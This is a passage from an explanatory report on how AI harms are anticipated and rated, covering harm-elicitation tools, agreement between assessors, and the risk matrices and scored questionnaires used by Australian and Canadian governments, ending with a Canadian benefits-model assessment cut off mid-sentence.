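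Prompts had the same effect here as in the classroom. When the sentence mentioned financial strain, answers about hiring and loans included more harms to people's money and opportunities. Describing an error as repeated instead of single did not significantly change the kinds of harm in the answers. That could be a problem for foreseeing harms that build up slowly, although Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the change from singular to plural may have been too slight to notice.

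Nine specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results. They found harms they believed they would have missed, but pointed out that the assessor now has to review a long list instead of thinking one up. They disagreed about whether a team should use the tool first or only after making its own list.

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) study which harms people expect from biases in how a system is built, tested or used. Examples are representation bias, where the training data leave out part of the population, and measurement bias, where the data record a poor substitute for what matters. They wrote 40 short scenarios, each combining one of five biases with one of two fields, disease diagnosis or hiring, and one of four stakeholders in that field, such as the patient, marginalised patients, the developer or the hospital.

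After a one-hour lecture, 251 students each read two scenarios and chose up to two harms per question from a fixed list. GPT-4 also gave about 16 responses per scenario. In a scenario where a diagnostic model was too simple to fit the data, 80% expected harm to the patient's health. In another, where developers had tested a hiring system on unrepresentative data, 72% expected applicants to lose opportunities.

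Most of the finer patterns are uncertain. The expected harms clearly differed between biases in only one of the eight combinations of field and stakeholder, marginalised patients (p = 0.001). Four others met only a loose threshold of 0.10. The analysis also linked unrepresentative training data to "technology-facilitated violence" against developers of the hiring system (p = 0.004), but that result comes from 12% of the responses, or about two people. Tantalaki and colleagues report that some students chose this harm when the scenario contained no violence.

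ECHO can help a team decide which design choices to examine for which people. But participants could not add harms to the list, and the limit of two meant that the study did not measure how many they could think of.

### Language models and past incidents

Language models can also draft a list of harms by themselves. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) compared GPT-4 with other models, including two they trained on harms reported in the news. They collected 91,930 articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries, of which 17,590 mentioned negative impacts. Mistral-7B, a small model trained on this material, described harms about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4 and another general-purpose model tended to miss whole categories of harm that the news-trained models identified.

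Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may have different gaps. The method is still useful because a team can compare a model's draft with harms that journalists have reported.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), a newer system, compares a planned product with 2,034 past incidents from the AIAAIC repository on features such as the technology, the users and the setting. It shows the five closest incidents, with a scenario for how something similar could happen and initial ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency. Participants in a 21-person study suggested further features, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups, which Tang and colleagues added.

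A language model acting as judge rated the original system's choices above those of a simpler one in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products that appeared later. Tang and colleagues checked a sample of the verdicts against human judgement. However, a language model had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the system, so the percentages may reflect what language models score as relevant more than what helps an assessor.

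None of these studies followed a product after release to see whether the listed harms occurred. Farsight and AHA! measured how many harms people named or how varied they were, ECHO measured which ones people chose, and RiskLens measured which incidents a judge preferred. To test foresight properly, researchers would need lists made before the release of real products and reliable records of what happened to users. They would also need to record design changes, because if a team foresees a harm and removes its cause, the correct warning will look like a false alarm.

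### What residents of San José contributed

Developers tend to think first about product faults. Before using any aid, most participants in the Farsight study asked how the product might fail, for instance by summarising an email wrongly. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, report that residents of San José, California, raised a different sort of problem when the research institute Data & Society helped the city assess a camera system.

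The city was testing cameras on a municipal vehicle to detect potholes, blocked cycle lanes and illegal dumping, as well as tents and vehicles that people were living in. Residents feared that the city would use the detections to penalise homeless people instead of helping them find housing. They asked what the technology was for, and pointed to high rents and long waiting lists for shelters.

This harm does not require any technical fault. Better accuracy might make it worse, because a camera that identifies every tent could expose more people to penalties than one that misses half of them. Engineers cannot determine by testing the model whether people will be penalised, because that depends on what city officials do with the results. Residents know how officials have treated them before and can describe consequences that a developer may never see. However, many participants worked for immigrant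 rights, and the city contacted organisations for homeless people separately, so it is unclear how many homeless people spoke for themselves.

During the assessment, *The Guardian* published a front-page article about the cameras. After a public outcry, the city moved away from detecting tents and lived-in vehicles and focused on road safety, which residents had told the assessors was a priority. Young and Kneese, whose institute ran the assessment, credit the article with getting the city to act. They note that assessments rarely include a way to make an organisation follow the findings, and recommend reporting directly to senior decision-makers and holding more of the sessions in public.

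### Agreement between assessors

Assessors can differ widely in how they rate the same harm. Farsight's raters reached an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. One harm was that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation. On a scale of 1 to 4, three raters gave it 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. Both averages are 2.7, which hides that one rater gave the harm the lowest possible score on both.

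Expertise does not ensure that assessors agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists followed the same instructions to rate eight aspects of safety and quality in 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most.

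Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. A clinician who puts safety first may want the chatbot to direct a suicidal user to a crisis line at once, while one who values engagement may fear that this will end the conversation. Adding more raters would give a more stable average without settling which approach is right.

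Other studies found much better agreement on narrower questions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight raters each answered 21 technical questions about a threat. A formula then turned their answers into a severity band, which matched the original rater's band in 111 of 120 cases. This shows that people can apply the rubric consistently, but not that the formula gives the right severity.

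In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were within one level in 96.7%, though two people choosing at random would be within one level 62.5% of the time. The assessors disagreed mainly when a document described a control but they could find no direct evidence that anyone enforced it. A one-level difference can change a decision, since on the UK toolkit's scale a risk rated 3 for both likelihood and impact scores 9, while one rated 4 for both scores 16.

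Agreement can also be high when raters judge an existing output or event. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators gave identical harm ratings to 79% of GPT-4o's responses, and most disagreements across the models tested were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". Refusals had their own level on the scale, which probably made agreement easier. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people and a language model classified incident reports. The human raters agreed well on whether a report described an injury involving an autonomous vehicle (kappa 0.80), but the model agreed with them less (0.51).

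These studies use different statistics, so their figures are not directly comparable. They suggest that raters agree more easily about what a system did, or about its technical features, than about how a person will react to it. The psychiatrists had the full text of every answer but still had to imagine how a reader would react, which is the judgement labelled P2 in the earlier drug-dose example.

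Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving expert disagreement instead of averaging it away. In a release assessment, each person could rate the harm separately and give a reason before the team discusses it. If two clinicians rate a risk 2 out of 5 and a third rates it 5, the decision-maker should see all three ratings and their reasons. Recording only the average of 3 would suggest a moderate risk, which none of the clinicians reported.

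## Australia's risk matrix for government AI

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends that federal officials record the highest rating when assessors are uncertain or disagree, so an official would record the highest of those three ratings. Canada's questionnaire for government systems treats unknown answers in the opposite way. The Australian agency writes the federal government's policy on its own use of AI. Its recommendation appears in the *Inherent risk assessment* guidance for the AI impact assessment tool, a form in which a government team describes a planned use of AI, rates eight risks with a risk matrix and explains each rating.

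According to the agency's *Implementation* (2025), the current policy requiring assessments took effect on 15 December 2025 and binds all "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", broadly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the federal government. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requirements give the other entities until 15 December 2026 to begin assessing new uses and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones. A team must finish its assessment before the system goes live. An entity may replace the form with an internal process if that process includes all the form's provisions and gives ratings at least as high.

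The agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) calls for an assessment of AI uses that could do more than insignificant harm if they fail, that materially influence administrative decisions, that affect the public directly without human review, or that involve personal, sensitive or classified information. Grammar checkers and AI-assisted web searches normally fall outside the policy.

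### Eight risks and five levels of consequence

The assessor rates the risk of:

- reduced access to government services
- unfair discrimination
- stereotyping or demeaning portrayals
- harm to individuals, communities, groups, businesses or the environment
- loss of privacy
- security problems that arise from the data
- security problems that arise from the system
- damage to the government's reputation or to public confidence

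For each one, the assessor chooses a level of consequence with the help of descriptors in the agency's *Appendix*. The fourth risk covers people, businesses and the environment in a single row:

| Level | People | Businesses | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | "no real harm to the public" | No real harm | No real harm |
| Minor | "Isolated incidents mildly affecting the public" | Manageable costs | Limited disturbance |
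| Moderate | "Noticeable negative effects on the public" | Losses that affect competitiveness | Obvious pollution or loss of habitat |
| Major | "Significant public harm causing distress and potentially lasting damage" | Substantial losses and layoffs | Substantial pollution and loss of biodiversity |
| Severe | "Widespread, profound harm and severe distress" | Bankruptcies and major job losses | Irreversible damage to ecosystems |

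The row produces one rating, so an official who sees only "major" cannot tell whether the assessor was worried about injured people or a polluted river. The descriptors mention financial losses only for businesses, so an assessor would have to count a family's wrongful loss of benefits as general "harm" or "distress".

The levels also mix how bad a harm is for each person with how many people it reaches. If a chatbot's advice kills one person, the effect is far from mild but not widespread, so an assessor could defend either "moderate" or "major". The Queensland Government's *ICT Risk matrix* for technology projects and systems has separate rows for individual safety, distress and clients' financial losses, and any direct threat to life counts as "critical", the top level. The financial row is less helpful because its levels are simply minor, moderate, significant and substantial loss.

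The 2024 federal pilot had a ninth question, about AI that influences decisions affecting people, businesses or the environment. The question's severe level included "potentially endangering lives", the only mention of danger to life in the agency's *Risk consequence rating advice* for the pilot. The agency has dropped the question, and the current descriptors mention neither death nor injury. It kept the question about reputation, whose severe level includes a minister losing confidence in the agency responsible.

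### The matrix and the highest-rating rule

The assessor then rates likelihood and reads the risk off a matrix. The pilot version, with the pilot's probability bands, was:

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% and above) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
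| Possible (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (under 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

These cells come from the agency's *Threshold assessment* and match those on an older federal page, *Risk assessment for use of AI*. The agency supplies the current matrix in a downloadable Word template, and assessors should take ratings from it in case the cells or bands have changed.

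In the pilot version, teams counted planned controls when they rated each risk. Teams now rate inherent risk, counting only the standard controls that already exist, so they can no longer avoid the longer assessment by promising a safeguard they haven't built.

The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating. The *Introduction* to the tool explains that if all eight are low, a senior officer can approve the use and end the assessment. If any is medium or high, the team must complete eight more sections on topics such as fairness, safety and privacy. For a high rating, the team must also report to the official accountable for AI in its agency and place the system under a board or senior executive. If the agency goes ahead, it must inform the Digital Transformation Agency and review the system at least once a year.

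Taking the highest rating prevents seven low ratings from diluting a high one, as they would in an average. However, a system with one medium risk gets the same overall rating as a system with eight, although the second may well be more dangerous. Taking the highest rating also makes false alarms more common. If a system deserves eight low ratings, and each has an independent 10% chance of coming out too high, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The advice to choose the higher rating when in doubt raises that chance further. At this stage a false alarm takes up only staff time, so erring upwards is reasonable, but a team that routinely gets "medium" for harmless systems may stop taking the rating seriously.

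### Two risks in the wrong order

A matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. For example, a severe harm might have a 6% chance of occurring and a moderate harm a 75% chance. The first is "unlikely" and the second "likely", both on the pilot's scale and on Queensland's, where unlikely means 6 to 25% and likely means 51 to 75%. A moderate harm counts here as 30 units and a severe harm as 100. These values are invented, since the federal documents give none. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm.

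| Risk | Rating in the federal pilot | Expected loss if severe = 100 | Expected loss if severe = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely and severe (6%) | High | 6 | 60 |
| Likely and moderate (75%) | Medium | 22.5 | 22.5 |

If a severe harm counts as 100 units, the risk rated Medium has almost four times the expected loss of the risk rated High. At 1,000 units, the matrix ranks the two risks correctly. Their expected losses are equal when a severe harm is 12.5 times as bad as a moderate one, because 75% is 12.5 times 6%.

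Under the pilot's likelihood bands, an unlikely severe harm can have a 5% chance of happening and a likely moderate harm a 90% chance. Severe harm must therefore be more than 18 times as bad as moderate harm for the unlikely severe risk always to be greater. Harm to "broad segments of the public" may well be that much worse than "noticeable" effects, but nobody has written the ratio down, so a reviewer cannot challenge it. Queensland's matrix rates both risks High, which avoids ranking them wrongly but leaves officials to decide in some other way which deserves attention first.

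### Cox's results

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that such errors are hard to avoid. A matrix can correctly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and it can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Its ratings are a poor basis for dividing a safety budget, and two people may rate the same risk differently because judging uncertain consequences is subjective.

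Cox also defined properties that a sound matrix should have. Krisper (2021) explains them in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. "Weak consistency" means every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one. "Betweenness" means a small change in the inputs cannot move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top. "Consistent colouring" means risks with the same rating are about the same size.

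The Australian pilot matrix does fairly well on weak consistency and betweenness. It is weakly consistent if a severe harm is more than 12 times as bad as an insignificant one and more than 6 times as bad as a minor one, and if a major harm is at least twice as bad as an insignificant one. Few people would dispute those ratios. The matrix also satisfies betweenness, because no Low cell touches a High cell, even at a corner.

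The matrix does not have consistent colouring. It rates both a one-in-a-million chance of a severe harm and a 90% chance of a moderate one as Medium. Even if a severe harm counts as 1,000 units and a moderate one as 30, their expected losses are 0.001 and 27. The matrix rates a 4% chance of a moderate harm as Low, although its expected loss of 1.2 is over a thousand times that of the one-in-a-million risk. Any matrix has this problem to some degree because each cell covers a range of risks, and Krisper credits Cox with proving that full consistency is impossible.

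Krisper reproduces one of the two five-by-five matrices that meet Cox's conditions when both scales rise in equal steps. This matrix has 17 Low cells and 3 High ones, compared with 6 Low and 8 High in the Australian pilot. In Cox's matrix, unlikely severe risks are Low and likely moderate risks are Medium, the reverse of the Australian order, because equal steps make a severe harm only about twice as bad as a moderate one. The Australian ratings make sense only if consequences rise much more steeply than that.

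Cox's most striking result is that a matrix can do worse than ranking at random when the probability of hazards falls as their severity rises. In a two-by-two matrix, for example, probability and severity might each run from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5. A risk is Low if both values are below the line, High if both are above it, and Medium otherwise. If the two values add up to 0.75 for every hazard, a hazard with values of 0.35 and 0.40 is Low and has an expected loss of 0.14, while one with values of 0.65 and 0.10 is Medium and has an expected loss of 0.065. Every Low risk in this set has an expected loss above 0.125 and every Medium risk has one below it, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two categories wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

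The risk-management blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that such negative correlations are common in practice. They are likely in AI systems too. A chatbot may give slightly wrong answers every hour and dangerous ones a few times a year. But the correlation is rarely as strong as in the example, and a weaker one does less damage.

### Compressed ranges, scores and hidden uncertainty

Krisper describes 24 problems with risk matrices, several of which also apply to numerical methods. One of the most relevant to AI is range compression, which occurs because each category covers a range of values and hides the differences between them. Krisper borrows an example from Cox about two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. The first leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent", the top band, but an ounce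 is a negligible spill and ten pounds is a marginal or critical one, so the second leak gets the higher rating. Yet the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much. The top likelihood level in the UK toolkit has the same weakness, as the drug-dose example showed.

Bands also mean that a small difference in likelihood can change the risk rating. In the pilot matrix, a major harm is rated Medium at a 30% chance and High at 31%. No assessor could defend a distinction that fine, yet it determines whether a board has to oversee the system.

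Another problem is adding or multiplying risk levels. An ordinal scale gives the order of its levels but not the distance between them, so their sum or product has no defined meaning. Other numbers in the same order would be just as legitimate, and changing the numbers can change which risk looks worse. Suppose one risk has likelihood 5 and impact 1, and another has likelihood 2 and impact 3. Multiplying gives 5 and 6, so the second looks worse. If the five levels are instead numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is one of the numberings Krisper lists, the same two risks score 16 and 8, and the first looks worse.

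Krisper gives an example of an inversion, where the smaller risk gets the higher score. It compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On two four-point scales, the car scores 6 and the plane 4. Krisper puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, half the plane's 200, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the inversion is worse than Krisper says.

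This objection applies more to the UK toolkit, whose users multiply likelihood by impact, than to the Australian form. Australian officials look up ratings in a table and take the highest, which requires only that the ratings be ordered. The objection also applies to a radiotherapy method in which specialists multiply three ratings. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) acknowledges that neither this product nor an average across raters is formally valid.

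Matrices also hide uncertainty. An assessor who believes that the chance of a harm is somewhere between 1% and 50% has to choose "rare", "unlikely" or "possible", and the Australian rule requires "possible". A colleague who had measured a rate of 50% would choose the same word, and for a severe harm both would arrive at a rating of High. The difference appears only in the assumptions that the form requires assessors to document, so someone who sees only the overall rating will miss it.

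### How people read the words and the grid

Official scales give the same words different meanings:

| Word | Australian federal pilot | Queensland | UK toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Under 5% | 0–5% | Under 5% |
| Unlikely | 5–30% | 6–25% | 5–20% |
| Possible | 31–60% | 26–50% | 20–50% |
| Likely | 61–90% | 51–75% | 50–80% |
| Almost certain | 91% and above | Over 75% | Over 80% |

A harm with an 85% chance of occurring is rated "likely" in the federal pilot but "almost certain" in Queensland and London. An official who moves from the Queensland government to the federal one has to relearn the terms, and a supplier who sells the same system to both may reuse ratings that mean different things in each.

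Krisper, citing 1999 psychological research by Windschitl and Weber, argues that people misinterpret probabilities even when a scale defines them exactly. People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. In the pilot matrix, an assessor who avoids "severe" and writes "major" lowers the rating of an "unlikely" risk from High to Medium.

Few experiments have tested risk matrices. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Matrices did not always present risks better than plain text. When the scales rose unevenly, labels that rose in the same way helped people understand the matrix. Making the cells larger towards the severe end also seemed to help, though less.

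These findings are relevant to the Australian form, whose five evenly spaced labels suggest five even steps. If a severe harm has to be at least 18 times as bad as a moderate one for the ratings to make sense, the labels should show that. But the experiments measured how well people understood risks that others had already rated, so they cannot show whether better labels would improve the ratings. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) surveyed people with experience in occupational safety to find headings that would help assessment teams tell neighbouring levels apart.

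### The case for keeping matrices

Julian Talbot, who writes about risk management, defends matrices, arguing that they give a workshop timely results and present complicated information concisely, but concedes that inexperienced or biased people can produce misleading ratings with them (Talbot, 2018). Elsewhere, Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings but disputes how far they apply. Talbot argues that examining a poorly defined matrix apart from the information people put into it does not reflect real results, just as a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose does not reflect how people use the drug.

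The reply is partly persuasive for the Australian form, where the matrix rating determines how much further work a team must do. Two Medium risks of very different sizes both lead to the full assessment, so failing to distinguish them matters little at that point. The more serious error is rating a risk Low when it should be higher, because that can end the assessment.

An assessor can get a false Low by rating the likelihood of harm for a single use. In the pilot matrix, this can move a moderate harm from High to Low. The same choice also changed the drug-dose chatbot's score on the UK scale. The pilot's definitions refer to the "foreseeable future", which suggests that the assessor should count all uses in that period, but they do not specify its length.

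Talbot's argument rests on experience, with little measurement to support it. Cox found little research that rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, and Krisper found hardly any more 13 years later. Krisper recommends dropping matrices. Assessors would instead estimate a range for each factor, simulate many combinations, and compare the resulting spread of losses with what the organisation will tolerate. Krisper's research group is developing a method of this kind for cybersecurity. Krisper concedes that numerical methods can also miss an important factor, and that it may take years to learn whether an estimate was right.

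For AI, the numbers are often missing as well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a research workshop, observes that developers' safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) are not meant to estimate likelihood and impact, and that people who imagine scenarios often work separately from people who estimate quantities. Until that changes, a government team with a week to assess a chatbot will probably rate its risks in words. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk software, sensibly advises teams to spend less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and more time working out how an accident could happen and whether the critical controls are reliable.

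### New South Wales drops likelihood

New South Wales, unlike the federal government, uses built-in rules to calculate whether a system's risk is low, medium or high. Officials answer 16 questions about such things as the system's autonomy, its data and the decisions it influences. The first assessment takes about 15 minutes. Under the state's old framework, agencies judged the level of risk themselves, which could take 40 hours or more. Daniel Ward of the state's Office for AI said on the NSW Government website that agencies needed something faster and "a less subjective method of assessment".

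*Building Trust in Government AI*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes a risk model that CSIRO helped the state refine and test. The model had already moved away from rating likelihood against impact before CSIRO's work on it. It separates intrinsic risks, which exist whether a person or a machine does the task, from design risks, which depend on how a government agency builds the system. Intrinsic risks, such as irreversible harm and effects on vulnerable people, make a use high-risk by default. Better design can reduce design risks, such as a high level of autonomy or the lack of any way to correct a mistake.

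The software applies several layers of rules. Some detect dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress. Another catches high risks that those rules missed. A final layer adds up a score and compares it with the earlier layers' results, so that a mismatch can reveal an unusual case. This still involves arithmetic on ordered answers, but the assessment no longer depends on the score alone.

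The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services. The chatbot is high-risk because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. The agency must obtain privacy, security and legal reviews and submit the system to an independent committee. Under the federal matrix, an assessor would first have to judge how likely the chatbot was to harm somebody.

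The new questions should make ratings more consistent, since people agree more readily about a system's features than about its effects. The designers made the difficult judgements in advance, when they chose the rules and weights. If they gave one feature too little weight, every agency will now make the same mistake. An official who knows of an unusual danger also has less room to act on it than one who fills in a matrix by hand.

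CSIRO reports that the rules gave the expected results when the team tested them on more than 2,400 uses of AI. Only 20 of these were reference cases with a known rating, drawn from real government projects, examples in European law and recorded incidents. Even if those 20 were a random sample and the rules rated all of them correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 14%. The test also compared ratings with other ratings, not with harm that people later suffered. iTnews reported in *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* that agencies will not have to reassess existing systems that have changed little, so some old self-assessments will remain in force.

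## Canada's scored questionnaire

Like New South Wales, Canada's federal government calculates a system's risk level from officials' answers, but it uses a single point total instead of several layers of rules. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it uses an automated decision system. The Secretariat sets management rules for federal departments and maintains the questionnaire.

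The directive covers administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as granting a visa or a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive applies to a system even if it only assists an officer who makes the final decision. A tool that summarises documents for office staff would normally fall outside the directive.

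### How the points add up

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, which covers consultation and controls. Each answer earns points based on how much risk it adds or removes.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
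| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The impact questions cover effects on rights, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and the environment, including how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. The data questions cover topics such as personal information and security classification.

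The risk points add up to a raw impact score. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum (62 of 77 points), the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76%.

For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 90/169, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. If it also has 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it in Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would get no deduction and stay in Level III. The deduction lowers the level only for projects a little above a boundary, which for Levels II and III means raw scores from about 86 to 99. A project with all 169 risk points would still score 85% after the deduction and remain in Level IV.

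The deduction does not depend on which risks the controls address. A department can earn it with audit trails, change logs and privacy measures even if none of them would prevent the most serious harm. Under ISO 14971, by contrast, a manufacturer must rate each risk again with the controls for that risk in place. A department can also get credit on some questions merely for having a procedure, as a student noted in Johnson and Heidari's classroom test.

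Adding up the areas creates another problem, because low scores in some areas can offset very high scores in others. Suppose a system gets the maximum score for project, decision and impact, and zero for system, algorithm and data. Its total is 22 + 8 + 52 = 82 points, or 49%, which puts it in Level II. A real system would score above zero on data, and 18 points there would raise this one to 59% and Level III. But a system with the worst possible effects on people still needs points from technical questions to reach Level III, where a human must make the final decision. Australian officials avoid this problem by using the highest of their eight ratings.

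### What each level requires

The directive attaches duties to each level. In its 2023 version, the main ones were:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human | A human |
| Explanation | General explanation published | Reasons given to each person refused | Reasons given to each person refused | Reasons given to each person refused |
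| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) |

The project whose score drops from 53% to 45% therefore no longer needs a human to make the final decision or the department head to approve the system. Some duties apply at every level, including testing for unintended bias, monitoring outcomes, getting legal advice and telling people how they can challenge a decision.

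The government amended the directive again in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the changes as including more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, more detailed questions in the assessment and more space to explain a system's effects. The government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed more specific measures. People would receive notice of automation even at Level I, an assistant deputy minister would approve systems at Levels I and II, and departments would record complaints, unexpected impacts and staff overrides. The recording requirement would help with unlisted harms, because departments would have to collect evidence of effects that the questionnaire didn't cover. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the directive, according to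 *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting NIST's framework to Canadian rules.

### Unknown answers

An official who does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a control it cannot confirm. For risk questions, however, the rule can understate the risk. Australia instead advises rating risks higher when unsure.

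Suppose a project has 80 points, and officials do not know the answers to three risk questions that could each add 4. Under the rule, the project scores 80, or 47%, which is Level II. With the worst answer to all three, it would score 92, or 54%, which is Level III. A team that never asks its supplier whether the system combines several sources of data can therefore get a lower score than a team that asks and learns that it does.

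The Secretariat gives no reason for the instruction, but the timetable partly justifies it. A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when many answers are unknown, and again before launch, to check that the results match the system it built. By then it should know most of the answers. However, the same instruction applies the second time, and the Secretariat has kept it through at least one revision of the questionnaire, since an older version of its guidance contains it too. It would be safer to mark each unknown answer and calculate the total twice, once using the lowest-scoring options for those answers and once using the highest. If the two totals fell in different levels, the department would know which answers it had to find before launch.

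### Why the government chose points

Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, two officials who oversaw the questionnaire, explained its design to Kaye for *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (World Privacy Forum, 2024). Hall said the points link a system's level of risk to the strictness of the rules for using it. The team sets the points for each question by judging how important that question is relative to the others. The use of personal data adds points.

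The Secretariat says the questions follow government policy, ethics and administrative law, which requires officials to act fairly, stay within their powers and give reasons. It consulted public institutions, universities and civil society when developing them. The questions' basis in law and policy helps explain why data questions carry more points than impact questions. A department that uses sensitive personal records has legal obligations even if nobody loses money, so the total is better understood as a measure of how much scrutiny a decision system needs than as a forecast of harm.

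Two officials can easily agree on whether a system uses personal information, and an auditor can check their answer. The government also avoids imposing the same burden on every system, and outsiders can use the published answers to examine how a department reached its result. The weights are still judgements, and the officials' explanation to Kaye does not include any test of them against harm that people later suffered.

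### The Employment Insurance assessment

One published assessment, of a model for Employment Insurance claims, shows what the points can miss. Employment Insurance pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. When new information arrives, often from an employer, staff may have to recalculate a claim to check whether the person received the right amount. About 300,000 of these recalculations have arisen each year since 2013, and the number exceeded 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, the department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it the same. The programme could then close the cases with no predicted change and give officers the rest.

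Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* records the department's answers to an older version of the questionnaire, whose totals are not directly comparable with today's. The model scored 30 points, which placed it at Level I. Its 29 mitigation points did not reduce its score.

| Area | Points | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 18 | Personal information (4), several data sources (4), links to other computer systems (4), use of people's information in decisions about them (2), four other answers (1 each) |
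| Impact | 9 | Partial automation (2), seven other answers (1 each) |
| Project | 2 | Slower service without the system |
| Decision | 1 | The decision concerns social assistance |

The data questions contributed 18 points, three fifths of the total. A program that only copied the same records between the same systems would have scored most of those points too, even though it could not deny anyone money. The question about economic interests, which is closest to the harm a benefits model is most likely to cause, contributed one point, the same as the question about ecosystems.

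Level I brought almost no further duties. The department did not have to commission an expert review, train staff, notify claimants or analyse how the model affected different groups. It answered "No" when asked whether it had carried out such an analysis of its data and whether it had consulted anyone outside the federal government.

The department also answered "No" when asked whether clients were particularly vulnerable and whether the stakes were very high. The first answer is hard to accept for a programme that supports people without work, some of whom will have little savings. The department did not make the reasonable argument for a low rating that, because the model deals with terminated or dormant claims, many of the people affected may have found jobs by the time it examines their files.

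The department did not really explain several of its ratings. It pasted in the same paragraph to justify its answers on the duration and reversibility of effects, on rights and freedoms, and on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. That paragraph describes a smaller backlog and better use of officers' time, which are reasons to buy the model but don't show that its mistakes do little damage. The department used a second paragraph, about officers being able to focus on cases that matter, to explain its ratings for both health and ecosystems.

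Some answers also seem inconsistent. The department reported that the model would interface with other computer systems, which added 4 risk points, and that the information stayed in a closed system with no connection to any other, which added a mitigation point. It also said that the process was not difficult to interpret or explain, but that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations when required. Each pair may have an innocent explanation, such as different readings of "closed". A reviewer would have asked for that explanation, but Level I does not require one to be appointed.

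### What 90% accuracy leaves open

Only the rating for economic interests has an explanation specific to the harm. The department wrote that the model "accurately identifies claims with no change in benefits at a rate of ...". In the worst case, it would label a claim as unchanged when the person was entitled to a higher benefit.

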